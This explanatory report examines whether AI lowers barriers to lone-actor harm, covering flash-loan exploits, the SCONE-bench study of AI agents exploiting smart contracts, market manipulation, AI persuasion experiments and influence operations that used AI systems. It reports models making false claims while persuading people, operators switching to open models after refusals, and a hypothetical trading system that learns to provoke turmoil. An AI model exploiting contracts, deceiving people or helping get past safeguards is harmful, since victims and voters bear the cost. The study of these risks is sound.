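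According to Anthropic, AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged. An attempt pays if the probability of success multiplied by the value of a success to the attacker is larger than the cost of trying. In a hypothetical case where 1 in 100 attempts succeeds and each costs $5,000, the target must be worth more than $500,000. If the cost drops to $20, a target worth a little over $2,000 is enough. A school or a small clinic that was never worth attacking might therefore become a target, and the total damage could be large even if no single attack does much.

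An attacker who steals data, though, still has to find a buyer or frighten the victim into paying before he can profit, and either can expose him. Damaging a water supply requires getting past separate controls and understanding the machinery behind them. These obstacles have little to do with writing code, and the man who broke into 14 companies apparently didn't overcome them. Attacking smart contracts would have left him less to do, because their code holds the money.

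## Financial attacks with little or no capital

A smart contract is a program that can hold and pay out money by itself and runs on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. People use smart contracts to trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency without a bank or broker, which is known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. A thief who finds a flaw in a smart contract can make it pay him directly.

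Many financial attacks require money upfront, though. Pushing a price up requires buying a lot, and profiting from a fall requires a position that gains from it. For someone with a few hundred dollars, this could be as much of an obstacle as needing a permit, depending mainly on whether anyone will lend them the money.

### What a broker checks

To trade shares or futures, an individual needs an account with a broker, who must do a know-your-customer check before opening it. Trading with borrowed money also requires a deposit, called margin, as security against the trader's losses. At a margin of 10%, a $2 million position requires a $200,000 deposit.

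Brokers also check orders before they reach an exchange. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block an order if it would take the customer over a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name without these checks.

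This check is mandatory and comes before any order goes through, including the first. But it only compares the order with a limit, so it reveals little about the customer's purpose. Someone who places affordable orders to mislead other traders will usually pass.

Brokers and exchanges also keep AI agents from entering the market by themselves, according to *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. An agent can trade only through an account that belongs to a person or company. The AFM says fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread, but it worries that people may set up unauthorised routes around the brokers as agents improve. It wants a named person or company to be responsible for every agent that can place an order.

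Decentralised finance (DeFi) has no broker to ask users who they are or what they want. Anyone can send instructions to a smart contract, which carries them out if they satisfy its code. DeFi lenders can hardly sue an anonymous borrower who doesn't repay, so they protect themselves by requiring a deposit. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that borrowers normally had to deposit assets worth 125% to 150% of the loan. A person with no money could therefore borrow nothing until lenders began to offer flash loans, which need no deposit.

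### Loans that last for one transaction

A single blockchain transaction can contain many steps, such as a loan, several trades and a repayment. The blockchain carries out either all of them or none. If the last step fails, the blockchain cancels the earlier ones too, and no balances change, except that the sender still pays a processing fee.

In a flash loan, the borrower takes the money, uses it and repays it within one blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction and the lender still has the money. Barring a flaw in the software, the lender can't lose anything, so it needs no deposit and has no reason to ask about the borrower's income or plans. The borrower can take everything the lender has available. By September 2020 the largest lender, Aave, offered more than $1 billion.

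Flash loans have legitimate uses. A trader can borrow money, buy a currency on one exchange, sell it on another where the price is slightly higher, and repay the loan. Qin and colleagues describe a trader who borrowed about $2 million in July 2020 and made $16,182 this way. Most of the 5,616 flash loans they found at Aave between January and September of that year were used for such trades or to sell defaulting borrowers' collateral.

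On 18 February 2020, an attacker took out a flash loan of 7,500 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from a lending program called bZx. The loan was worth about $2.1 million at the time. The attacker used part of it to distort the market price that bZx used to value collateral. bZx then lent them more ether than their collateral was really worth, and they repaid the flash loan and kept the difference. The attacker gained 2,381 ether, or about $635,000, and paid a transaction fee of $118.79. A conventional DeFi loan of the same size would have required a deposit of roughly $2.7 million to $3.2 million.

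The attacker gained more than 5,000 times the fee, and a failed attempt would have cost little more than the fee. In an ordinary market, someone who tries to move a price and fails can lose much of the money they spent. A flash loan removes the need for capital and most of the risk.

A flash loan works only if the whole attack fits into one transaction. In another attack three days earlier, the attacker borrowed 10,000 ether but was left with a separate debt, which he paid off in small amounts over two days. He made about $350,000, but he could have lost money if prices had moved against him during that time. A flash loan also can't pay for anything outside the blockchain, such as a rented office or a plane ticket.

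Even with the loan, an attacker has to find a program that can be misled and work out the right sequence of trades. Qin and colleagues wrote software that calculated better amounts for each step in under 13 milliseconds. With those amounts, the attacker of 18 February could have made $1.1 million, much more than they did. Once capital is free, the main remaining obstacle is skill, which AI systems may be able to supply.

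### How much AI agents could steal

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test that measures how much money AI agents could steal by attacking smart contracts. It came from a project by Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The test consists of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent attacked each contract on a private copy of the blockchain, so no real money was at risk. It got the contract's code, programming tools and 60 minutes. To pass, it had to write a script that increased its balance of the blockchain's currency by at least 0.1 units.

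Together, ten AI models succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Their training data may have included accounts of some of the real thefts from these contracts, so the researchers looked separately at thefts that took place after that data ended (1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for the others). Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these later contracts, or about 56%, and could have stolen up to $4.6 million.

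Two flaws accounted for 92% of that sum, so the other 17 yielded an average of about $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million in total, $3.5 million of it from a single case. GPT-5 solved the same case but took only $1.12 million, because it searched less thoroughly for other places where the same flaw occurred. A flaw's value depended mostly on how much money the contract held and had little to do with how complicated the flaw was.

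Xiao and colleagues calculate that the simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months over a year. Solving one additional valuable case can multiply a model's total, so the success rate, which rose from 2% to about 56% in the same year, is better evidence of improvement.

The benchmark also gives the agents a large advantage, because every contract in it has a flaw that somebody has already exploited, and a real thief wouldn't know in advance which contracts are flawed. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on contracts with no known flaws. From the 9.4 million contracts added to the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025, they kept the 2,849 that handled recently traded tokens, had public code and had at least $1,000 available in the relevant markets. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined all of them once, and both found two new flaws. The table shows the results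 for GPT-5, which was cheaper to run.

| GPT-5's scan of new contracts | Result |
|---|---|
| Contracts examined | 2,849 |
| Total cost of running the model | $3,476 |
| Average cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Flaws found | 2 |
| Average cost per flaw | $1,738 |
| Average simulated takings per flaw | $1,847 |
| Average profit per flaw | $109 |

The total profit was about $218. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500, and the scan would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either. The same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available.

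Xiao and colleagues expect such attacks to become more profitable. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model processed to produce a working attack fell by about 70%. If the cost of the scan fell by as much, the profit per flaw would rise from $109 to roughly $1,330. An attacker could also rule out unpromising contracts before scanning. But this assumes that nobody else finds the flaw first, and in both cases somebody else found it independently. A friendly hacker rescued the money at risk from one flaw and returned it to its owners. An attacker used the other to take about $1,000, four days after the AI agent discovered it.

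The experiment did not test whether someone with little capital could carry out these attacks. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, worth more than $1 billion at October 2025 prices. A real attacker could replace some of that with a flash loan, but only for attacks that fit into one transaction, and the published results don't show how many do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the skill and search costs involved than about the capital required. The search cost $3,476, which many people could afford.

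Engineers at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency, got weaker results in April 2026. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* reports that their AI system, which had learned from past thefts, always found the flaw but couldn't fully design a profitable attack. The attacker of 14 companies had similar trouble making money from his access. The a16z engineers had not yet been able to test Claude Mythos Preview.

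Developers can use the same agents to examine a contract before publishing it, at a cost that is trivial compared with the money the contract may later hold. That doesn't help the users of contracts that developers no longer maintain. The researchers tried to warn the developers of both flawed contracts, but one never replied and they found no way to contact the other.

### The thefts of April 2026

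In April 2026, attackers stole almost $600 million from two decentralized finance projects, Drift and KelpDAO. Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who investigates North Korean thefts for the blockchain forensics company TRM Labs, told Bloomberg he strongly suspected that the attackers had used AI to plan both thefts.

Nobody has found direct proof that the thieves used AI. The investigators whom Bloomberg interviewed infer it from the sophistication and methods of the attacks, how hard the targets were to find, and the sudden increase in the number of thefts. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) is more cautious than Carlsen and reports only that the company's analysts have begun to speculate about AI. The sophistication may instead reflect the skill of the thieves, who also had ample help.

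Drift (2026) reports that the security consultancy Mandiant has attributed the theft from Drift's exchange to a North Korean group. Drift described the preparations in an earlier statement. In the autumn of 2025, people who claimed to represent a trading firm approached members of Drift's team at a cryptocurrency conference. They had convincing professional histories, met the team again at conferences in several countries, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money on the exchange. Drift concluded that the operation had taken six months and required an organisation with considerable resources. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives the same account of the meetings and the deposit in *Drift Protocol Exploit*.

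The attackers then emptied the accounts with 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes, according to TRM Labs. Nearly all the work came before those 12 minutes, and much of it was gaining people's trust. A flash loan could not have replaced the $1 million, because the money had to stay on the exchange for months to make the firm look genuine. A lone actor with an AI system might have written the malicious software, but he would still have lacked the money and the people to send to conferences.

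As a modest check, Drift required the supposed trading firm to fill in a form about its strategy before setting up its investment fund on the exchange. The firm did so and answered detailed questions. Shortly before the theft, Drift had removed a compulsory delay on important administrative decisions. Drift, which puts its losses at $295.7 million, plans to bring such delays back when it reopens, along with alerts about unusual proposals. Other DeFi companies are considering automatic limits on large withdrawals. DeFi companies can therefore add their own checks and delays, though these would reduce some of the speed that attracted their customers.

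The KelpDAO theft also took about six weeks. On 6 March, attackers tricked a developer at LayerZero, whose software connected KelpDAO to other blockchains, and six weeks later they stole about $292 million. LayerZero says that the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike, as well as independent researchers, attribute the theft to a North Korean group. According to Bloomberg, the thieves used most of what they stole as collateral for loans from Aave, which made Aave's depositors fear that the collateral was worthless. The depositors withdrew about $9 billion in two days.

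The thieves lost access to about $75 million when the body that oversees Arbitrum, one of the blockchains they used, froze it. They exchanged about another $175 million for bitcoin, mostly through THORChain, a service that doesn't require identification. Large exchanges check their customers and share warnings about stolen funds, so a thief without experienced money launderers may find it hard to spend a large sum, even if he splits it up. These checks come too late to count as checkpoints on the theft, but they can reduce the reward.

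Smaller thefts better fit the description of a lone actor. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counts 207 thefts in the first half of the year, up from 83 a year earlier. Smart contract flaws accounted for 125 of the 207. The total loss fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million, and the median theft brought in about $219,000. Attacks on companies' staff, passwords and signing systems made up about 15% of cases but caused roughly 76% of losses. That leaves at most about $233 million for smart contract attacks and all other thefts combined.

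Some of the security researchers who spoke to Bloomberg regard the rising number of attacks as a clear sign that criminals use AI. TRM Labs attributes the increase to the growing number of smart contracts available to attack. Both explanations may be right, and the number of attacks alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes. So far, the typical flaw in a smart contract has cost its victims a few hundred thousand dollars, but some flaws have cost far more. Xiao and colleagues mention that in November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer because its code rounded some amounts in the wrong direction. A lone actor who finds a flaw like that could do far more damage than a bank robber.

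### A trader in his parents' house

Navinder Singh Sarao, the best-known example of one person disturbing a regulated market, did so without AI. He traded futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from his parents' house in west London. From 2009 he repeatedly placed large orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept them, which is known as spoofing. Other traders lowered their prices in response to what looked like heavy selling, and Sarao profited from the movement. He paid a programmer to automate part of this.

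In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% within the day and recovered most of the loss in roughly half an hour. Sarao was spoofing that day. In their first official report, in 2010, American authorities emphasised a very large sale by an investment company, but they later said that Sarao's orders had contributed to the crash. Economists still disagree about how much. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing and agreed to forfeit about $12.9 million.

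Sarao had a brokerage account and enough money to support his orders, so he passed the identity check and met the margin requirement. Neither was meant to detect whether he intended to cancel the orders. Rule 15c3-5 came later and covers securities, not futures, but a similar limit on the size of his orders would not have revealed his intention either. The exchange recorded every order under his account, so the authorities could reconstruct what he had done, although they didn't charge him until 2015.

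Sarao's case suggests that an AI system could make such a scheme easier by writing the program he paid for, but it couldn't supply his margin. He had built up his capital over years of mostly successful trading, which few people can do. The need for money therefore still limits how many people can spoof a large market, though it does little to stop those who already have the money, including employees of trading firms.

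### Moving a price with a false report

A person can also move a market without placing an order. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and tweeted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and regained it almost as quickly once the agency denied the report. The Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

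On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with an AI image generator, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered after local officials said there had been no explosion.

A much larger movement followed a false post in April 2025, when markets were already falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. The AFM reports that an account with just over 1,100 followers claimed Trump was considering a 90-day pause. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, then fell back after the White House denied the claim. Much larger accounts and a television channel contributed to the movement by repeating the story.

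The one case that probably involved AI had the smallest effect. The trusted sender in 2013 and traders' hopes of good news in 2025 seem to have mattered more than a convincing picture. AI can produce many more false reports, but traders may become more suspicious as they see more of them.

None of these cases required capital, though profiting from them would have. Someone who bet $10,000 of his own money on a 0.3% fall, as in the Pentagon case, would gain $30 before costs if he didn't borrow more. If he had correctly timed the whole upward swing in April 2025, he would have gained about $850. To make a large profit, he would need a lot of money or a large loan, and he would have to close his position before anyone corrected the report. A broker would also have his name and a record of a suspiciously well-timed trade. The need for capital therefore discourages people who want to get rich,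 but not people who only want to cause confusion or are content for others to lose money.

Regulators worry that automated trading will make markets more sensitive to false information. A single fake report could in theory set off hundreds of trading programs within seconds, without anyone placing a misleading order, according to AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026). Many programs now react to news and social media, and those that use the same sources may all buy or sell at once. An attacker could also plant false material on websites that AI systems often consult. Brokers' filters offer little protection, because the attacker sends no order and each firm that reacts trades within its own limits. The AFM thinks that supervisors should start looking for manipulation in the data that trading systems use, and that they may have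 to reinterpret European market abuse rules to do so.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in April 2025 that a trading system that learns from experience might discover that it earns more when markets are in trouble, and then act in ways that make trouble more likely. This could happen without anyone instructing it to or intending harm. The system would belong to a firm with plenty of capital, so the warning supports the claim that authorised traders can do harm but gives little evidence of what an outsider could do.

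In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, proposed non-binding safeguards for AI agents at financial firms. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that they include limits on what an agent may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. Agents could still make smaller transactions without approval. A person at the firm who has to approve a large trade might notice that the news behind it is false. But when the news is true, a firm that waits for approval will lose money to faster rivals, so firms have a reason to set the threshold high.

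## Information operations

An information operation is an organised attempt to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind it. Its operators may run fake news sites, comment as imaginary citizens or hold private conversations with voters. They can post a false report under an invented name from a free social media account, whereas a trader who wants to profit from one needs a brokerage account and has to prove who he is.

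### Speech without prior approval

Liberal democracies deliberately avoid checking speech in advance. Since *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, the American Supreme Court has treated official bans on publishing something, known as "prior restraint", as almost always unconstitutional. In 1971 it let newspapers go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that this endangered national security. The European Court of Human Rights permits prior restraint but examines it very strictly. Most democracies consider official censorship a greater danger than lies, because an official who could block lies could also block criticism of the government.

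Information operations are also harder to punish than hacking or theft, because many political lies are legal. A person can sue over a lie about himself, but there may be nobody who can claim damages for a lie about an electoral commission, and its author may live abroad.

Control therefore falls mainly to platforms such as Facebook, X and Telegram, which remove posts and accounts mostly after publication. American law shields them from liability for most of what their users write. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that platforms also have a financial reason to be lenient, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that drive a platform's revenue.

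A few checks come before publication. Platforms may ask for a phone number before they open an account, limit how fast one user can post, and block copies of known child-abuse images. The largest platforms verify the identity of people who buy political advertisements. In most countries a radio station needs a licence.

The check on advertisers lets a platform see an advertisement and refuse it, but it doesn't cover unpaid posts, and a dishonest advertisement can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a criminal network, very likely in Cambodia, that used paid social media advertisements for a dating service to draw Indonesian men into a romance scam. Limits on new accounts don't stop determined operators either. In a 2026 case, Anthropic found a company running about a thousand fake accounts on X.

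### Producing, distributing and persuading

An information operation has to produce content, get it in front of people and change what they believe or do. AI systems have made producing content cheaper. According to Anthropic, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Human writers and translators would have cost far more.

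An information operation's total effect on opinion is the number of messages, times the average number of people who see each one, times the average change in opinion per view. If AI raises the number of messages a hundredfold while people spend the same time reading as before, the average audience for each message may fall almost a hundredfold, leaving the total effect almost unchanged. Researchers disagree about how far AI can raise the audience per message and the change in opinion per view.

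### What a conversation can change

The best evidence on *E* comes from two sets of experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 AI models about a political issue. The model argued for an assigned position, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average.

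A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. But many of the claims it then made were wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, that instruction reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

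Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding a second model that picked the most promising reply at each turn. Someone who copied this method could run it without an AI company's cooperation. But the second model was trained on more than 56,000 conversations with paid participants, and a lone actor would need to get similar data.

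In the second set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people. The analysis covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
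|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and still lost by 4.1 points.

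The AI's lead over human debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The AI seems to be more persuasive because it makes more claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, so an operator loses little by lying.

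To test whether people would also act, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Relative to a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing one's vote.

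When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

### Paid participants and people scrolling past

The participants had agreed to take part, earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes on the opinion chats. The researchers excluded people who failed a test of engagement. Someone scrolling on a phone may look at a post for two seconds. It is unclear whether people will hold long political discussions with an AI system outside a survey, which even the 2025 paper calls a critical bottleneck. Its participants stayed for seven exchanges on average, though they could have stopped after two without losing their fee. This suggests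 that they found the chats interesting, although they had already sat down to do a survey.

Paying people £12 an hour for a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 each, or £280,000 for 100,000 conversations. An operator who can't pay depends on volunteers. Suppose a post reaches 100,000 people and 1% of them, an illustrative figure, stay for a full conversation. If those 1,000 people shift by 13 points, the average shift across everyone who saw the post is 0.13 points. If the effect fades as it did in the experiments, about 0.02 points remain some months later.

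That could still matter in a very close election, if the right people reply shortly before they vote. Some operators also skip the public post and message voters directly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI systems to exchange text messages with voters.

### The dispute over swarms and demand

Schroeder and his co-authors, who include Nick Bostrom, think AI can raise *V* as well, by imitating a crowd. Their "swarm" is a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal, vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. One operator might run thousands of them. Because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, hundreds of apparently unrelated supporters can make a fringe view look normal. The agents can also like one another's posts, which may lead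 the platform to show them to more real users. A swarm would be harder to detect than older networks of fake accounts, which repeated the same text on the same schedule, a pattern that detection software looked for.

In the best-known earlier operation, Russia's Internet Research Agency posted propaganda on Twitter during the 2016 American election campaign. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of the limits of running operations by hand, and think AI can help overcome them. They say the harms they describe are possible and depend on how platforms respond.

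Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume far more than supply does. The minority who want it can already find more than they could read, and most other people rarely see it or take no notice. Better personalisation wouldn't change much, because language models don't give users the means to target particular people, and most recipients don't pay attention to the message.

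*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. *Influence and cyber operations* (OpenAI, 2024) likewise reports that the networks OpenAI had caught posting about elections in America, Rwanda, India and the European Union attracted no viral engagement. Of the deceptive activity the report describes, a hoax about the use of AI got the most attention on social media.

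The newer experiments weaken one part of the sceptics' case by showing that AI can change the minds of people who pay attention, but they don't show that more people will pay attention. A swarm would have to win that attention, and there was little sign in early 2026 that an AI system could do so on its own. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign and couldn't manage a network of personas effectively. Developers have since released stronger models.

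### What operations achieved in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the operations they uncover on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform without spreading) to 6. The table lists cases from Anthropic's report, OpenAI's February report, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

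| Operation | What the operators used | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts against American data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons on X | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 |
| French agency working for hire | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts | Little engagement | 2 |
| Turkish company's platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | No evidence that it reached real communities | 2 |
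| Russian promotion of a supposed research institute | Social media posts and Telegram channels | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers per channel | Low 3 |
| Russian articles about African politics | Facebook pages and an invented academic | About 3,000 followers for one page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | An existing radio station | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |

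All six operations used AI, but the last two spread furthest because news outlets carried their material. The radio station had been broadcasting for years before Claude wrote anything for it. Anthropic found that operations had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed their content.

A Russian operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57, on an account with 827 followers. The accounts may have differed in other ways, but the quality of the writing can hardly explain a gap in views of more than 2,600 to 1.

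None of these reports measures whether anyone changed their mind, and that can't be judged from view counts. Some of the views are also fake. The Malaysian platform's records included figures in the millions, but these came from the operators' own software, and one request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. A former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Her party still won a majority, though the claims may have lost it votes.

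The reports may also understate what such operations can achieve. AI companies often detect an operation while its operators are still preparing it, and ban them before they can build an audience. An operator who hides well, or runs an open-weight model on their own computer, won't appear in the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in showing that misuse of their products did little harm.

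Refusals and bans don't necessarily end an operation. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but his later status reports suggested that his colleagues had gone ahead without it. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen users move to open-source models after its safeguards hindered them. Operators could also switch to another model if they were given a system that was bad at producing propaganda because it had no knowledge of people.

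### One person without money or an audience

None of the six operations was the work of a lone actor. The Chinese campaign against critics and dissidents that OpenAI describes employed at least hundreds of people. Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, drew up plans for covert campaigns in Africa that included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious plan was budgeted at up to $600,000 a year. An AI system can do much of the writing and translating in such a campaign, but it can't supply local agents or an established audience.

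One person could instead publish many articles and hope that one spreads. None of the French agency's 8,913 articles spread widely. If each had independently had a 1 in 3,000 chance of doing so, the probability of that result would have been about 5%, so the true chance is probably lower, at least for articles like these. Someone who can produce thousands of articles for almost nothing might occasionally succeed, but he can't choose which article spreads or when, so this is a poor way to influence an election on a fixed date. Publishing in bulk also makes him easier to catch. Anthropic detected signs of coordination when the agency's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

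An operation has a better chance if it uses an audience someone else has built. The false tariff report of April 2025 spread this way, from a small account to much larger ones and a television channel. The African operation's invented academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and OpenAI found 53 articles under his name. One person with a chatbot could write and submit such articles for free. Editors are a checkpoint because they can refuse the articles, but they don't have to check an author's degree.

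A lone actor can sometimes reach a large audience without money or followers of his own, but he depends on luck or on other people's carelessness. Even if he reaches one, most readers may forget what they read.

An attacker who wants to hurt one person doesn't need a large audience. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI personas could bombard a journalist or politician with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the victim's replies. The argument about limited demand doesn't apply here, because only the victim has to read the abuse. They don't count cases, but Anthropic found a related one in which someone copied a real activist's account and used the copy to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran. A platform can close such accounts once somebody reports them, but by then the victim may have stopped speaking in public, or a contact may have given away something dangerous.

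## Small-scale biology and chemistry

Propaganda can be produced entirely at a keyboard, but making a dangerous substance also takes materials, equipment and a workspace, at least some of which must come from other people. A small laboratory rarely needs the planning consent and bank loans that slow the building of a power station, but several rules cover the purchases it would require.

| Checkpoint | Is it mandatory? | Whom it reaches | Where it stops |
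|---|---|---|---|
| List of controlled agents (US) | Yes | Anyone who holds or uses a listed agent | Agents that are not on the list |
| Review of experiments by the institution (US) | As a condition of federal funding | Universities and institutes with federal money | Most privately funded work |
| Screening of DNA orders (US) | As a condition of federal funding, fully from October 2027 | Funded buyers and their suppliers | Private buyers |
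| Screening of DNA orders (UK) | No | All suppliers and users, as guidance | Anyone who ignores the guidance |
| Screening of DNA orders (EU) | Proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers of DNA and of machines that make it | Not yet law |
| Sale of explosives precursors (EU) | Yes | Sellers, businesses and the public | Unlisted chemicals and weak solutions |
| Security of chemical sites (US) | Not since July 2023 | Sites with large stocks | Small purchases, even when it was in force |

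### Laboratories and their equipment

The American registration system for controlled agents comes closest to an ordinary permit. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it works with a listed agent, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. These rules apply whoever pays for the work, but they rely on laboratories to come forward. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that unlicensed American laboratories have operated until somebody discovered them by accident.

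University biosafety committees examine many experiments before they begin. Their members, unlike most lenders, can understand a scientific proposal, but they mostly look for the risk of an accident. A federal policy of July 2026 requires institutions with federal life-science funding to assess all their current and proposed life-science research, while the old rules mainly covered listed pathogens, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). An institution that violates the policy can lose its eligibility for funding for up to five years. Neither the committee review nor the funding penalty applies to someone who works in a garage with his own savings.

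In the EU and Britain, anyone who wants to genetically modify micro-organisms must notify the authorities before first using a laboratory for this, whoever funds the work. The safest work requires only notification, while the most dangerous kinds require consent, much like the general and specific permits for American wetlands. The system has the same weakness as the American register, because a person with something to hide won't notify anybody.

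Most laboratory equipment has ordinary uses in schools, breweries and clinics, and sellers need no permission to sell it. Export controls cover some specialised equipment, but only when it crosses a border. The main exception is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Governments have begun to treat the sale of one like an order for DNA.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

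Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA usually send its sequence to a company that makes it for them. Before accepting the order, the company can compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, verify the customer's identity, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, a DNA supplier argues that these checks must become compulsory.

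The United States began with voluntary screening guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how one executive order made screening a condition of federal funding, and how another, in 2025, left its future uncertain. The White House issued the replacement policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.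 A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions the institute has verified.

A researcher who breaks the rules can cost his whole institution its funding, and false statements can lead to prosecution for fraud against the government. But the policy does not apply to people and companies that take no federal research money. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everybody, while those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to require every supplier to screen, and bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers. Large American DNA companies support such a law, partly because they now compete with firms that skip the checks. The researchers and former White House officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in June also support it.

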